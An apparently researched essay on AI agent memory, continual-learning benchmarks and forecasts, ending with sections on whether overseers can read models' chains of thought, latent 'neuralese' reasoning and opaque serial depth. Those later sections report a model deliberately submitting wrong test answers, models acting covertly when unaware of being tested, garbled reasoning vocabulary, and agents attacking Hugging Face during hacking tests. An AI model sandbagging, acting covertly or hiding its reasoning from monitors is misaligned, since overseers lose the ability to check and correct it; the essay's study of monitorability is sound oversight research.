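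Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small transformers learned to imitate an optimisation program step by step. The larger ones reduced bias much faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the objective before they learned to pursue it consistently.

Averaging several attempts reduced the variance in proportion to the number of attempts. That works for exam questions, but an agent can't average 32 attempts at sending an email or using up a sample.

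Hägele and colleagues expect that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will often resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their tasks had well-specified goals, and they worry that bias would dominate if training rewarded the wrong thing. Cotra assumes that kind of training in her story about Alex.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the paper and its publicity switch between the technical definition of "incoherence" and the ordinary meaning. If the correct answer is 10 and a model gives it 999 times in 1,000 but says 14 once, its incoherence under the technical definition is 0.999, though most people would call it very consistent. *Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that a plausible hypothesis unrelated to the models could explain the same results.

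Another objection bears more directly on memory. The author of *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* lists three possible causes of these errors:

- the agent read the relevant information early on, but it no longer affects the decision;
- the agent never looked for information that it could easily have found;
- the agent took everything into account and still chose badly.

The author predicts that lost information causes most of the incoherence, especially in long runs, and proposes two tests. Researchers would first repeat the relevant information just before the decision. If the agent then acted correctly, forgetting was the cause. If it still failed, they would give it a chance to ask for more information. The post reports no results from either test.

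The prediction seems plausible for long coding sessions, where an instruction can be thousands of lines back. It is less convincing for the science questions, which are short and stay in context throughout. Incoherence rose on those questions too, so forgetting probably isn't the whole explanation.

### Do agents improve with experience?

An agent working on a six-month project has time to learn as well as fail. Researchers measure this learning by comparing the same agent's scores with and without its earlier experience, because a strong model can score highly without having learned anything during the project.

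Continual Learning Bench (Asawa et al.) tests agents in six domains: software engineering, radio signals, disease outbreaks, databases, poker and sales. Each has a hidden structure that an agent can discover only through experience. In the database task, for instance, the agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. The database has obscure table names, and some prices are in cents while others are in dollars. The agent gets up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

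The normalised gain is

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it has a gain of 0.15/0.60, or 25 per cent. The table also gives a reward, as a percentage, which uses GPT-5.4 without experience as the baseline for every system.

| Memory and model | Gain | Reward | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
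| Full history, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 22.3 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | 19.0 | $38.6 |
| Notepad, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 | 3.5 | $31.5 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 20.2 | 15.1 | $18.3 |
| Full history, GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1 | $18.4 |
| ACE, a growing playbook, GPT-5.4 | 8.6 | 4.6 | $62.8 |
| Notepad, GPT-5.4 | 7.8 | 8.0 | $14.3 |

The best system captured only a quarter of the available improvement. Agents learned most clearly in sales prediction and radio monitoring, and hardly at all in poker, the software task or the disease studies. They often kept early, mistaken beliefs after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

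With GPT-5.4, Mem0 matched the full history on gain but not on reward. Better-designed memory may improve on this. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) reports higher rewards on the same benchmark from a system that probes the environment as it curates its notes. The improvement held for GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Asawa and colleagues also distinguished stability, the ability to reuse old knowledge after a change, from plasticity, the ability to adapt to new conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable system but adapted less well, while GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no stability. Memory stored in a model's weights faces the same trade-off. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) argue that external memory only moves the trade-off to retrieval, where old and new experiences compete when context is limited.

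The order and content of the tasks also affect the result. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) built sequences in which later tasks can reuse earlier solutions or evidence, and compared them with ordinary sequences that don't guarantee this. The controlled sequences showed differences between memory designs much more clearly. In the ordinary ones, gains were often small and memory sometimes made agents worse. *ContinualSkillBench* uses longer sequences, with 100 connected subtasks in each of five domains, and found that working through them in order generally helped, but by widely varying amounts.

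The other two parts of AhaBench test what agents learn from an example. In one, an agent can ask up to 20 questions to explain a mysterious story. It first works through six other stories with progressively smaller hints, then attempts a seventh without hints. Cheng and colleagues compared its score on the seventh story with its score on the same story when it hadn't worked through the first six. Qwen 3.6 Plus improved from 24.5 to 37.1 points out of 100. The other four models' scores changed by between −3.8 and 5.9 points, and none of these changes was clearly different from zero.

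In the other part, a person teaches a computation and the agent applies it to new inputs. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94 per cent of the new problems after seeing the answer, an explanation and working code for a related problem, and 6 per cent after seeing only the answer. GPT-5.4 solved 78 per cent and 34 per cent. Research is mostly closer to the answer-only condition, since an experiment gives a result but not the method that would have predicted it.

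The test most like Alex's work is Continual AutoResearch, from Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*. Agents work through three to five related machine-learning problems, normally with 30 minutes for each. One copy keeps its conversation and files from problem to problem, and another starts afresh every time. The researchers compare the first solution, the final solution and the efficiency of the search:

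U = (1/B) · ∫ best score so far dt

where B is the time allowed and the integral runs from 0 to B. Suppose one agent reaches a score of 0.6 after 6 minutes and 0.8 after 15. Its efficiency is (0.6 × 9 + 0.8 × 15)/30 = 0.58. Another that submits nothing until it reaches 0.8 after 15 minutes gets 0.40, although both finish with the same result.

The table shows how many points agents gained, on a 100-point scale, by keeping their earlier work.

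| Model | First solution | Efficiency | Final solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +1.8 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +7.0 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +1.3 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −1.0 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Experience made every agent faster, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended up with clearly better solutions. Agents with experience were ahead by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through the time allowed, but by only 1.2 points at the deadline. Most of the advantage came from producing a working solution sooner. Once the researchers adjusted for the timing and quality of the first solution, experience no longer gave any agent an advantage.

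Qin and colleagues then replaced the continuous session with cards on which agents had summarised their earlier experiments, including the evidence and when each lesson might fail. Some agents got cards from related problems and others from unrelated ones. Relevant cards improved the first solutions of three of the four models but slowed them down over the whole task. The fourth, Sonnet 4.6, showed the opposite pattern. In one case, very specific cards kept it using a weaker type of model.

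Most of these comparisons rest on a single pair of runs, and the longest sequence lasts two and a half hours under the normal time limit. On the synthetic problems, the efficiency advantage generally grew as agents worked through the sequence, so a longer series might show larger benefits, though it would also give a wrong lesson more chances to affect later tasks.

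## Whether transformative impact depends on better memory

AI agents so far learn little from their own work. If most of a worker's value comes from months spent getting to know a project, an agent that starts afresh each day will have limited impact however clever it is. But if a clever agent can catch up each morning by reading good notes, this limitation may hardly matter.

### The case that it does

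The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued for the first view in a widely read essay. He had probably spent over a hundred hours building language model tools for his show, to do jobs such as tidying transcripts and picking clips, and he rated the results five out of ten. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and working out what his audience liked. The models didn't improve because they lost whatever he had told them when each session ended.

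Patel compared the situation to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom makes one attempt and leaves at the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Patel thought no set of instructions, however polished, would make this work.

The comparison is strongest for skills that are hard to put into words. Patel accepted that written summaries are better suited to software than to most other work. Even in software, though, Claude Code would often undo an optimisation that he and the model had worked out together, because the summary it wrote during compaction left out the reason for the change.

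Patel thought that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would have disappeared. He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, and even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He expected the value of AI to jump at that point, because copies of one model could learn many different jobs and pool what they learned.

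Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel several months later that this emphasis on continual learning was "important and correct". He said that a human isn't an artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the usual definition, because a person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on learning it. He imagined a first superintelligence as a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows little and learns to become a programmer or a doctor.

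Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed argue in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. If they are right, no amount of training before release would be enough. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting, an obstacle to such updating, "totally curable".

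### A zero out of ten

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to make the gap measurable. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and divide that into ten abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, each worth 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
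| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Storage covers three abilities: linking new pieces of information (4 points), remembering the gist of stories and events (3), and recalling things word for word after a delay (3). Both models scored zero on all three. Retrieval is a separate ability that concerns information learned in training.

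Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows and document search as "capability contortions", meaning strengths that hide a weakness. They argue that long windows fail for tasks needing days or weeks of accumulated context. But an agent with a notes file could presumably recall a short text after a delay, which is one of the storage tests. The zero score for storage therefore depends partly on whether the file counts as part of the system.

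A model with full marks for everything except storage would have a total score of 90, although Hendrycks and colleagues say it would suffer from "amnesia". Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting all abilities equally and doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reports geometric means, which multiply scores instead of adding them, so one very low score greatly reduces the result. GPT-5's working-memory scores average 43.8 out of 100, but their geometric mean is only 1.9 because the model scored zero on sound.

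No later official scores seem to exist. In August 2026 the definition's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, thinks the gap will close soon. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expect ordinary engineering to supply every missing ability except long-term storage, which they think needs a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models. Khoja gave a 50 per cent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and 80 per cent by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident. A score above 95 requires more than half the points for storage, so he is also forecasting that developers will largely solve memory.

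### The case for notes, long windows and many copies

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* draws an analogy with flight. Engineers built aeroplanes with powerful engines and fixed wings, without having to copy how birds flap theirs. In the same way, large context windows, good retrieval and increasingly capable models might be enough for AI to have a transformative impact, even with frozen weights.

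Reading speed supports this view. Suppose an agent rereads 500,000 tokens of project notes every morning. At 0.7 words per token, that is 350,000 words, which would take a person about 23 hours at 250 words a minute. A human researcher could not work this way, but GPT-6 Astra could reread the notes for only $5 to $10 a day. A hundred copies could also read the same notes and start work immediately, whereas a company that wants a hundred experienced employees has to train each one.

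The agent still has to use the notes sensibly. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes an irrelevant note about apples that Claude ignored but Kimi K2.5 always mentioned. It predicted that models would keep getting better at using notes, and that such memory would become quite useful over 2026 and 2027.

Several people go further and say little else is missing. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Transformer, expects continued scaling to produce "something indistinguishable from how humans do it". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was less sceptical than Patel on many points in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He has said that models stuck near their current level without continual learning could still have "a transformational impact".

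Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be "not as difficult as it seems". He suggested training models specifically to learn within their context, or updating their weights while they process it. Amodei thought existing ideas could solve the problem, whereas Lambert thought nobody would have to work on it separately.

Patel's essay also drew replies about which advance would come first. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a 50% chance of human-like learning by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel's estimate. He argued that AI would first become a superhuman programmer and then speed up research on everything else, including memory. Until then, he expected developers to use a cruder method, retraining a model on its recent work every week and eventually every day.

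Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought that something other than memory was the bottleneck for most useful tasks. Agents at the time failed at three-hour programming tasks mainly because they got confused, which better memory wouldn't fix. He agreed that models learn on the job much worse than people, and thought this was because they can't reliably tell whether they did something well and learn too little from each experience. He saw both as differences of degree that developers could make up for with more computation and practice, so he expected fully automated AI research before any model learned as efficiently as the best humans.

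If Kokotajlo and Greenblatt are right, Patel could be correct about how valuable memory is and still wrong about what the lack of it would delay. AI research needs less unspoken context than most jobs because much of the work exists as code and test results. Automating AI research might be enough to produce the better memory that AI needs for other jobs.

### Sholto Douglas's forecast for 2026

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. "Satisfying" is vague, but if it means learning the way a good employee does, the forecast looks wrong, because the year is almost over and the gains in Continual Learning Bench are modest.

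Companies sell partial solutions. Inc. Russia describes Trajectory, an 18-person start-up that raised $45 million at a valuation of $300 million. Its founders compare ordinary models to brilliant graduate students in their first job. A customer connects an open-source model to its work software and collects data on the model's performance, and the platform then retrains the model automatically. This is close to the periodic retraining that Kokotajlo described. Harvey, a legal AI company, uses the platform to teach models the finer points of contract analysis. Sequoia, the venture capital firm that published Sutton's interview, led the funding round, so it has a financial interest in the idea that models need to keep learning.

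Patel had made a more cautious forecast in December 2025. He expected laboratories to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, and he thought it would be real progress but would need another five to ten years to reach a human level. So far his forecast fits events better than Douglas's. He also softened his earlier expectation of a sudden jump, because he now thought that no company would capture most of the gains from a first, limited version.

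### Who kept the context in 2026?

AI systems did some very large pieces of work in 2026 without human-like memory. This work is evidence about memory only if it's clear where the systems got their context.

One was the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, which covered 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. At an illustrative ten tokens per line, the code comes to 5.4 million tokens, more than five times what a context window of a million tokens can hold, so no agent could have held all of it at once. But a port starts from a working program, which in this case people had written over years. The old code shows what almost every part of the new code has to do, and anyone can run both versions on the same input and compare the results. The port shows that agents can do months' worth of programming without remembering all of it, at least when somebody has already made most of the decisions.

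Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, and that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, which lets a computer check every step. At ten tokens per line, the original would fill 174 context windows, while the shorter version would fit in one.

In such a project, Lean keeps track of much of what an agent would otherwise have to remember. Once Lean has accepted an intermediate result, an agent can use it without knowing the proof, and a false step can't go undetected and invalidate later ones. A biology project has no such checker. If Alpoge kept the overall plan in his head while Claude filled in steps, he also supplied part of the project's long-term memory.

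Anthropic's research is closer to the work Cotra had in mind for Alex. In September the company reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and people still supervised what Claude led. If Claude's weights stayed fixed during use, as is standard, the increase came from better models and better records, which supports the view that existing methods can achieve a lot.

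Those records are substantial. Mowshowitz's *AI #190* describes Scion, a code storage and management system that a small team at Anthropic built in five months to replace GitHub. A new copy of Claude can use such a store to look up what people and earlier copies changed. But a figure for who led the work doesn't show who remembered its purpose. A supervisor who says "we tried that in May" is supplying long-term memory, which is easy to overlook when measuring automation.

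Agents did worst at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Those researchers had spent months on the subject and knew what a good answer would look like. It's hard to tell whether the agents lacked that context or had poor judgement, which longer memory wouldn't necessarily improve.

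Qin and colleagues separated the two more cleanly by running the same model with and without access to its earlier work. In both the Claude and GPT families, the stronger model gained less from experience, in both its first and final solutions. In one series of tasks, they also gave GPT-5.6 Sol 15, 30 or 60 minutes per problem. With more time, experience improved the final solution less, because an agent without memory had longer to rediscover what it needed.

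This favours the view that intelligence can substitute for memory, but each of these problems was small enough to solve from scratch in an hour. If a project depends on lessons from six months of failed experiments, nobody can relearn them in an afternoon.

### What it costs to train on long tasks

An older version of this debate was about computing power. In her 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, and found that the answer depended heavily on what she called the effective horizon length. This is how much data a model has to process, on average, before it is possible to tell whether a change to its weights made it better or worse. She measured it in subjective seconds, where one subjective second is the time a model needs to process as much as a person does in a second. In simplified form,

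training computation = F × H × N

where F is the computation per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length, and N is the number of samples that training needs.

H can be about a second for predicting the next word, because feedback arrives immediately. If feedback comes only at the end of a six-month project like Alex's, H is 3.6 million working seconds. With F and N unchanged, training would take 3.6 million times as much computation. Patel put the growth in computation for the largest training runs at more than fourfold a year. At fourfold a year, that increase would take about 11 years. He also thought this growth couldn't continue past 2030.

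He raised a related worry about AI agents that use a computer. If a task takes two hours, the agent has to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. At human speed, 20 consecutive rounds of trial and correction on a six-month project would take ten years. An agent working 50 times as fast could finish them in about ten weeks, but only if its experiments also ran faster.

The growth in task length since then can't settle how much H matters. METR's 50% time horizon grew roughly 200-fold from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, in just under three years. If training computation grew fourfold each year, it would have increased about 57-fold over that period. If the computation needed for training rose in proportion to the time horizon, better algorithms would have had to make up the remaining factor of 3.6, which isn't implausible.

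But a time horizon measures what a model can do after training, while H measures how much time passes before the model gets feedback during training. A model that completes a 12-hour task may have learned mostly from next-word prediction and much shorter tasks. Cotra's large multiplier applies in full only if a model has to learn everything from the final outcomes of long projects.

Suppose instead that a model learns its basic skills with little compute and then practises on 10,000 six-month projects rather than trillions. At the earlier estimate of 3.6 billion tokens per project, the practice would still take 36 trillion tokens. Halving the number of projects halves the number of tokens, so whether this kind of training is practical depends largely on Greenblatt's second problem, how little models learn from each experience.

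Memory during use could reduce the cost further, because a model that learned from each project would need less practice beforehand. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that if models will soon learn on the job, companies have no reason to pay for environments where models rehearse using a browser or Excel, and that if they won't, AGI isn't close. These aren't the only two possibilities, though, since Greenblatt's route to automated research relies on plenty of rehearsal and only modest learning on the job.

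### Evidence that would separate the two views

The most direct experiment would give two copies of one model the same project for several months. Both would keep complete notes and have the same compute budget, but only one would also update its weights as it worked. If that copy did steadily better, notes would be missing something important, as Patel thinks. If the two did equally well, the weak point would more likely be judgement or planning.

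Researchers could also record every reminder, correction and piece of background that a supervisor gives agents during a long project, and see whether the number falls as the notes improve. If the agents need as much help in the sixth month as in the first, people are still remembering things for them, however much of the work the agents officially lead.

Jobs in which little gets written down would be the hardest test for the second view. In 2025, Patel was still paying a person to edit his transcripts because the model couldn't learn his preferences. If employers start replacing people like that editor with models whose weights never change, that would be strong evidence against his argument. AI might instead transform mathematics and software, where proofs and code preserve much of the context, and leave the editor's job much as it was. Patel would then be right about most workers, but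 the models' inability to learn on the job might not delay a transformative impact if AI research is automated first.

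## Whether overseers can read what the model carries forward

When people supply a project's long-term memory, they know what it contains. If agents supply it instead, overseers can check what an agent remembers only by reading its memory. Notes, summaries and files are fairly easy to read because they are in ordinary words, as is a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. A key-value cache, a recurrent state or a changed set of weights is a long list of numbers. An operator can copy the numbers to a disk but can't tell by looking at them whether the agent has recorded a strange instrument reading or a plan to hide one.

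Written reasoning has already helped investigators. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the few ways to piece together what had happened.

### Seventeen bits per token

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000) bits, or about 17. The vector at the top of the illustrative 60-layer model has 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each, or 131,072 bits in total, about 7,900 times as many. An ordinary transformer uses this vector to choose the next token, then feeds only that token back into its first layer.

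Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that intermediate results stay in the key-value cache. But as with state tracking, only higher layers can use them unless the model writes them down.

The 131,072 bits are also an upper limit. Much of the vector may be redundant or useless for the next step, so the ratio overstates what a model would gain by keeping the vector.

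### Neuralese in *AI 2027*

In the scenario *AI 2027*, developers remove this bottleneck. The model passes its internal vector back to its early layers and can reason for many steps without writing anything. The scenario calls this "neuralese recurrence", and researchers also call it latent reasoning. *AI 2027* compares today's models to a person with short-term memory loss who has to keep writing down thoughts and reading them back.

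Long-term memory also changes from text notes to bundles of vectors. Some of these memory banks serve a single task, while others serve every agent at a company or in a type of job. Cotra's Alex similarly has a database that can hold pieces of Alex's activations.

The scenario assumes that each step could pass on over 1,000 times more information than a token does, but that researchers could no longer read the model's reasoning. They would have to ask the model for a summary, which it might falsify, or try to interpret the vectors. The scenario forecasts that by April 2027 research would have made the method more useful and cheaper to train. It also allows that the first AIs to automate AI research might still reason in mostly honest English, which would make bad intentions much easier to notice.

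No developer has announced a frontier model that works this way. Some developers use a more limited technique, the looped transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once per token. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer model that runs its middle two layers three times. Data pass through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, which gives the model the depth of an eight-layer one. The Chinese company Z.ai runs a block of 28 layers twice in its flagship model GLM-5.4, according to kv.by's *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4*.

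OpenAI may do something similar in GPT-6 Astra. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) traces this claim to an anonymous source. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, didn't deny it, but said the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". If he is right, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than those of earlier OpenAI models, though the cause is unclear.

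### Opaque serial depth

Pachocki's defence depends on how much reasoning a model can do between readable steps. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, call this opaque serial depth and define it as the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps. Suppose working out a harmful plan takes 1,000 layers of processing, each building on the one before. A model with 1,000 layers could finish the plan before writing anything, while a model with 100 layers would have to write at least nine times before finishing, and probably far more often, because a token holds so little information.

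Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made the definition more precise. Text counts as a readable step if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human material and developers haven't added new symbols. Training also mustn't send gradients back through the text, since that could turn the words into a private code.

Depth is then the number of stages in a circuit whose gates each combine two 32-bit numbers into one. For a standard transformer it is roughly

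layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ length⌉ + 17)

where width is the number of values in the internal vector, length is the number of tokens in the context, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because a circuit can add numbers in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on. For the illustrative model with a million tokens of context, the depth is

60 × (4 × 13 + 20 + 17) = 5,340

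With 1,000 tokens of context it would be 4,740, so a context a thousand times longer adds just 13 per cent. Redwood Research found no open model with a written chain of thought above 17,000.

If the model feeds its top vector back to its first layer, each new token adds another full pass to a path that never goes through text alone. The depth is about 5.3 million after 1,000 tokens and 5.3 billion after a million. Zhang (2026) proposes a model of this type in *Recurrent Looped Transformer* but says that any gains in reasoning have yet to be established.

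An ordinary model that writes 1,000 tokens also does about 5.3 million stages of computation in sequence, but it produces a readable token every 5,340 stages. The feedback model also writes tokens that a monitor can read, but its vectors carry a second line of reasoning alongside the text.

### Why linear recurrence adds less

Mamba and Gated DeltaNet also pass a state from token to token, but their depth doesn't necessarily grow in the same way, because Redwood Research defines depth by the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, regardless of how the chip runs it. The circuit may use up to 10²⁶ gates, a limit that presumably rules out a giant lookup table, which could make almost any computation look shallow.

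Two linear updates combine into one, so a circuit can cover a million of them in 20 rounds of pairing. In a DeltaNet layer with 128-by-128 matrices, each round takes about eight stages, one to multiply numbers and seven to add up the products. The 20 rounds take roughly 160 stages, which is more than the 89 for a whole attention layer in the illustrative model but far fewer than a million. Redwood Research also calls the increase moderate, although it finds the extra depth of Moonshot's Kimi K3 somewhat concerning.

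The nonlinear updates of an LSTM don't generally combine like this, so its depth can grow with every token. Mozer and colleagues want this sort of sequential computation for state tracking, and say that looping the layers a fixed number of times can't replace it. So the memory that would best follow a changing situation also allows the longest unread reasoning.

| What the model carries forward | Effect on opaque serial depth |
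|---|---|
| Chain of thought, text notes and summaries | none |
| Key-value cache | rises slightly with length |
| State of a linear recurrent layer | moderate increase |
| Result of running all the layers k times per token | multiplied by k |
| Top vector fed back at every token | multiplied by the number of tokens |
| Stored vectors that the model reads later | grows with the longest chain of memories |
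| Weights changed repeatedly during a task | large increase |
| Weights changed by training between tasks | none |

Low depth doesn't make a memory readable. The 94 MB of recurrent state in the illustrative hybrid could hold a fact that no overseer knows about, even though the model couldn't do much unread reasoning with it.

The last two rows are also hard to tell apart in a long project. Redwood Research exempts training between tasks because it sees this as separate from the model's reasoning. A model that worked on one project for six months and consolidated its memory into its weights every few hours would fall between the two rows. Weight memory that learns while reading, as in Titans, would presumably count as a large increase. Redwood Research is most worried about designs where earlier training has optimised these updates to be useful later, as it does in Titans.

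### What latent feedback has achieved so far

Wang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built a model that feeds its top vector back and still writes ordinary text. Its input at each step is

(W₁·h) ⊙ σ(W₂·e)

where h is the previous top vector, e represents the new token, W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, and ⊙ multiplies matching numbers. The function σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, so the token determines how much of each part of the old vector gets through.

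To keep training parallel, the researchers run the whole text through the model once in the normal way. They then shift every top vector one place to the right, combine it with the next token, and run the whole text again. In one schedule, 75 per cent of training batches had one pass, 22 per cent had two and 3 per cent had three, for an average of 1.28. The model stayed stable for 1,000 passes when training included the three-pass batches, but without them it became unstable when the feedback went on for longer than in training.

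With a billion parameters, the model matched or approached ordinary transformers trained on about 1.5 times as much text. The feedback added less than 1 per cent to the computation per token. The model also often wrote shorter reasoning, which suggests that some of the reasoning may have moved into the vectors. Shorter written reasoning saves money but gives overseers less to read.

The top vector may not be the best one to feed back. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Latent Feedback*, tried each block of layers as the source. The best was the seventh of eight in one model and the eighth of ten in another, perhaps because the last block is specialised for choosing the next token. They then let every layer read the deeper layers' results from the previous token. At 4 billion parameters, the average score on 17 tests rose from 45.1 to 47.0 per cent, and the method beat Wang and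 colleagues' design at all three sizes tested.

Related designs differ in what they feed back and how much computation this takes. PonderLM-2 (2025) adds an extra latent step for every token. *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra step by reusing a high-level state the model has already computed.

Looping has had mixed results. Digisensus' *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models* describes repeating the middle layers of two Qwen3.8 models without retraining them. None of the dozens of settings improved accuracy by more than chance. An earlier paper reported a gain of 2.6 percentage points on a 4-billion-parameter model and at most 1.1 points on a 30-billion-parameter model.

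Z.ai did retrain its model. It reports a clear improvement in a 30-billion-parameter test for about 10 per cent more training cost, with some of the largest gains in mathematics and long contexts. There were no independent tests at release. GLM-5.4 tends to reason and check itself for too long, so it evidently still writes out reasoning despite looping.

These gains are useful but modest. The feedback experiments used small models, and none of the results shows that a model can carry a long plan in its vectors and perform better as a result.

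### Will laboratories adopt it?

Feeding the vector back into the model is attractive mainly because it adds information for little extra computation, since the model has already computed the vector and would otherwise throw it away. *AI 2027* guessed that laboratories had held back because training would lose its parallelism. In the text "This is an example", for instance, the input for "an" would include a vector that doesn't exist until the model has processed "is".

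Wang and colleagues' method avoids this only for short chains. With k passes, training covers feedback over k − 1 tokens, so their three passes cover two tokens. Training directly on a 1,000-token chain of reasoning would take 1,001 passes over the text. Their model stays stable over long stretches, but that doesn't mean it has learned to use them for long chains of reasoning.

Reinforcement learning has to work out which steps led to a good result, a problem called credit assignment. With written reasoning, the model samples each token with a known probability, and training can raise the probability of the tokens in successful attempts. A vector fed back without random sampling has no such probability. Training can instead send gradients back through the vectors, which gives much more detailed guidance than a single score, but over thousands of steps this brings back the vanishing gradient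 problem.

Unlike written tokens, which stay the same, old vectors also go out of date when the weights change. Zhang's design therefore recomputes the entire history of states with the current weights before learning from an attempt.

Astral Codex Ten describes another advantage of written reasoning. Models are trained on a vast amount of human text, including people thinking through problems step by step, and no comparable data exists for reasoning in vectors. More loops also use more computation per token, so a user on a fixed budget gets fewer tokens.

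Modest looping and short-range feedback look likely to spread, because they require few resources and developers can add them late in training. It is much less certain that full neuralese will spread, but a laboratory could reach it gradually. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about the example it set. Redwood Research estimates that even doubling a model's depth through looping equals years of growth in ordinary models.

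Some researchers, however, want developers to disclose more. Pachocki and co-authors asked developers in a 2025 paper to report how well people can monitor their models' reasoning, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, want companies to publish depth figures as well. Anyone with a model's design can calculate its depth before training starts, so a company could set itself a limit and stick to it.

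### What the written reasoning leaves out

A model with low opaque depth can still write misleading reasoning. In an example from The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, a model listed all ten correct answers to a test in its reasoning, then submitted only five and deliberately changed two of them to wrong answers. A monitor could at least compare that reasoning with the submitted answers, but this is harder when the reasoning uses words in strange ways. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found models using "marinade", "overshadow" and "watchers" far too often and in unclear senses. Redwood Research's measure doesn't account for such garbling, because it depends only on the system's design.

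The reasoning text does affect behaviour, though. When the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the models' reasoning, the models took covert actions more often. Adding such remarks lowered the rate. Good behaviour in a test may therefore depend on the model recognising the test.

The amount of text is also an obstacle. The reduced estimate for Alex's project was 36 million tokens, or about 25 million words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 210 eight-hour days to read it all, but the project takes only 125. Overseers would have to leave most of the reading to other AI models, which can also miss things.

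### Reading the vectors directly

Anthropic has tried to translate internal vectors into English with natural language autoencoders. One network turns a vector into a description, and another tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards both networks when the rebuilt vector is close to the original.

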